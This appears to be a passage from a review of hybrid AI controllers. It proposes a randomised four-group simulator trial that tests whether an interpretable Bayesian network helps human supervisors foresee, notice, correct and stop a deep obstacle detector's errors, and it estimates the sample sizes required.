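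Wang and Chung describe the field as cautious and exploratory. They note that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, does not recommend using AI in such systems. In their study of human system interfaces, Amazu and colleagues report that process plants hardly use AI-based support systems.

Most of the hybrids described earlier ran only in simulation or on recorded data. The wind-tunnel controller worked in a real facility, but it contained no deep network.

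### The trial that is missing

A limited search found no trial in which people supervised the same deep controller with and without a self-organising map or Bayesian network. It also found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which operators supervised such a hybrid.

Such a trial could use a simulated car with a deep obstacle detector and a Bayesian network like the one in the fog example. Comparing the full system with the deep network alone would not be enough, because the Bayesian network might improve the driving even if nobody looked at it. A warning light might also help people as much as a full display. The trial therefore needs four groups, with participants assigned at random:

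| Group | Bayesian network affects the car | Warning light | Supervisor can read the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network alone | No | No | No |
| Hidden component | Yes | No | No |
| Warning only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full display | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The car should drive identically in the last three groups until someone intervenes. If the group with the full display does better than the group with only the warning, being able to read the network has helped. If the group with the hidden component does as well as both of these, the network has improved the car without improving human control.

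The researchers should plant different kinds of faults. One could be a wrong table entry, such as the detection rate in the fog example. Another could be a detector that becomes overconfident in snow while every table stays correct, which would show whether a normal-looking display makes supervisors less likely to notice the problem.

Each of the four tests of controllability needs its own measure:

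- *Foresee:* participants predict whether the car will brake in situations they have not seen.
- *Notice:* the researchers record how many faults participants report, how quickly, and how often they report one that is not there.
- *Correct:* engineers get a fixed time to repair the system, and the researchers test the repair on new drives to see whether it caused other errors.
- *Stop:* participants can stop the car at any time, and the researchers count both the collisions they prevent and the needless stops.

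The repair test should take place away from the simulated road, since nobody has time to edit a probability table just before a collision. Engineers who have only the deep network should be allowed to retrain it with different examples or a different reward, within the same time limit. All participants should also have equal training time, unlike those in the Bayesian problem-solving experiment.

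The trial would have to be large. Researchers need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. Seeing the price model's formula changed how well people caught its mistake by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group. The control-room experiment had 21 people per group in its timing results, so it could reliably detect only differences of almost 0.9 standard deviations or more.

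Testing each person on many drives would reduce the number of people needed, but the faults must stay rare. If half the drives contained a fault, supervisors would watch far more closely than they would during months of uneventful driving.
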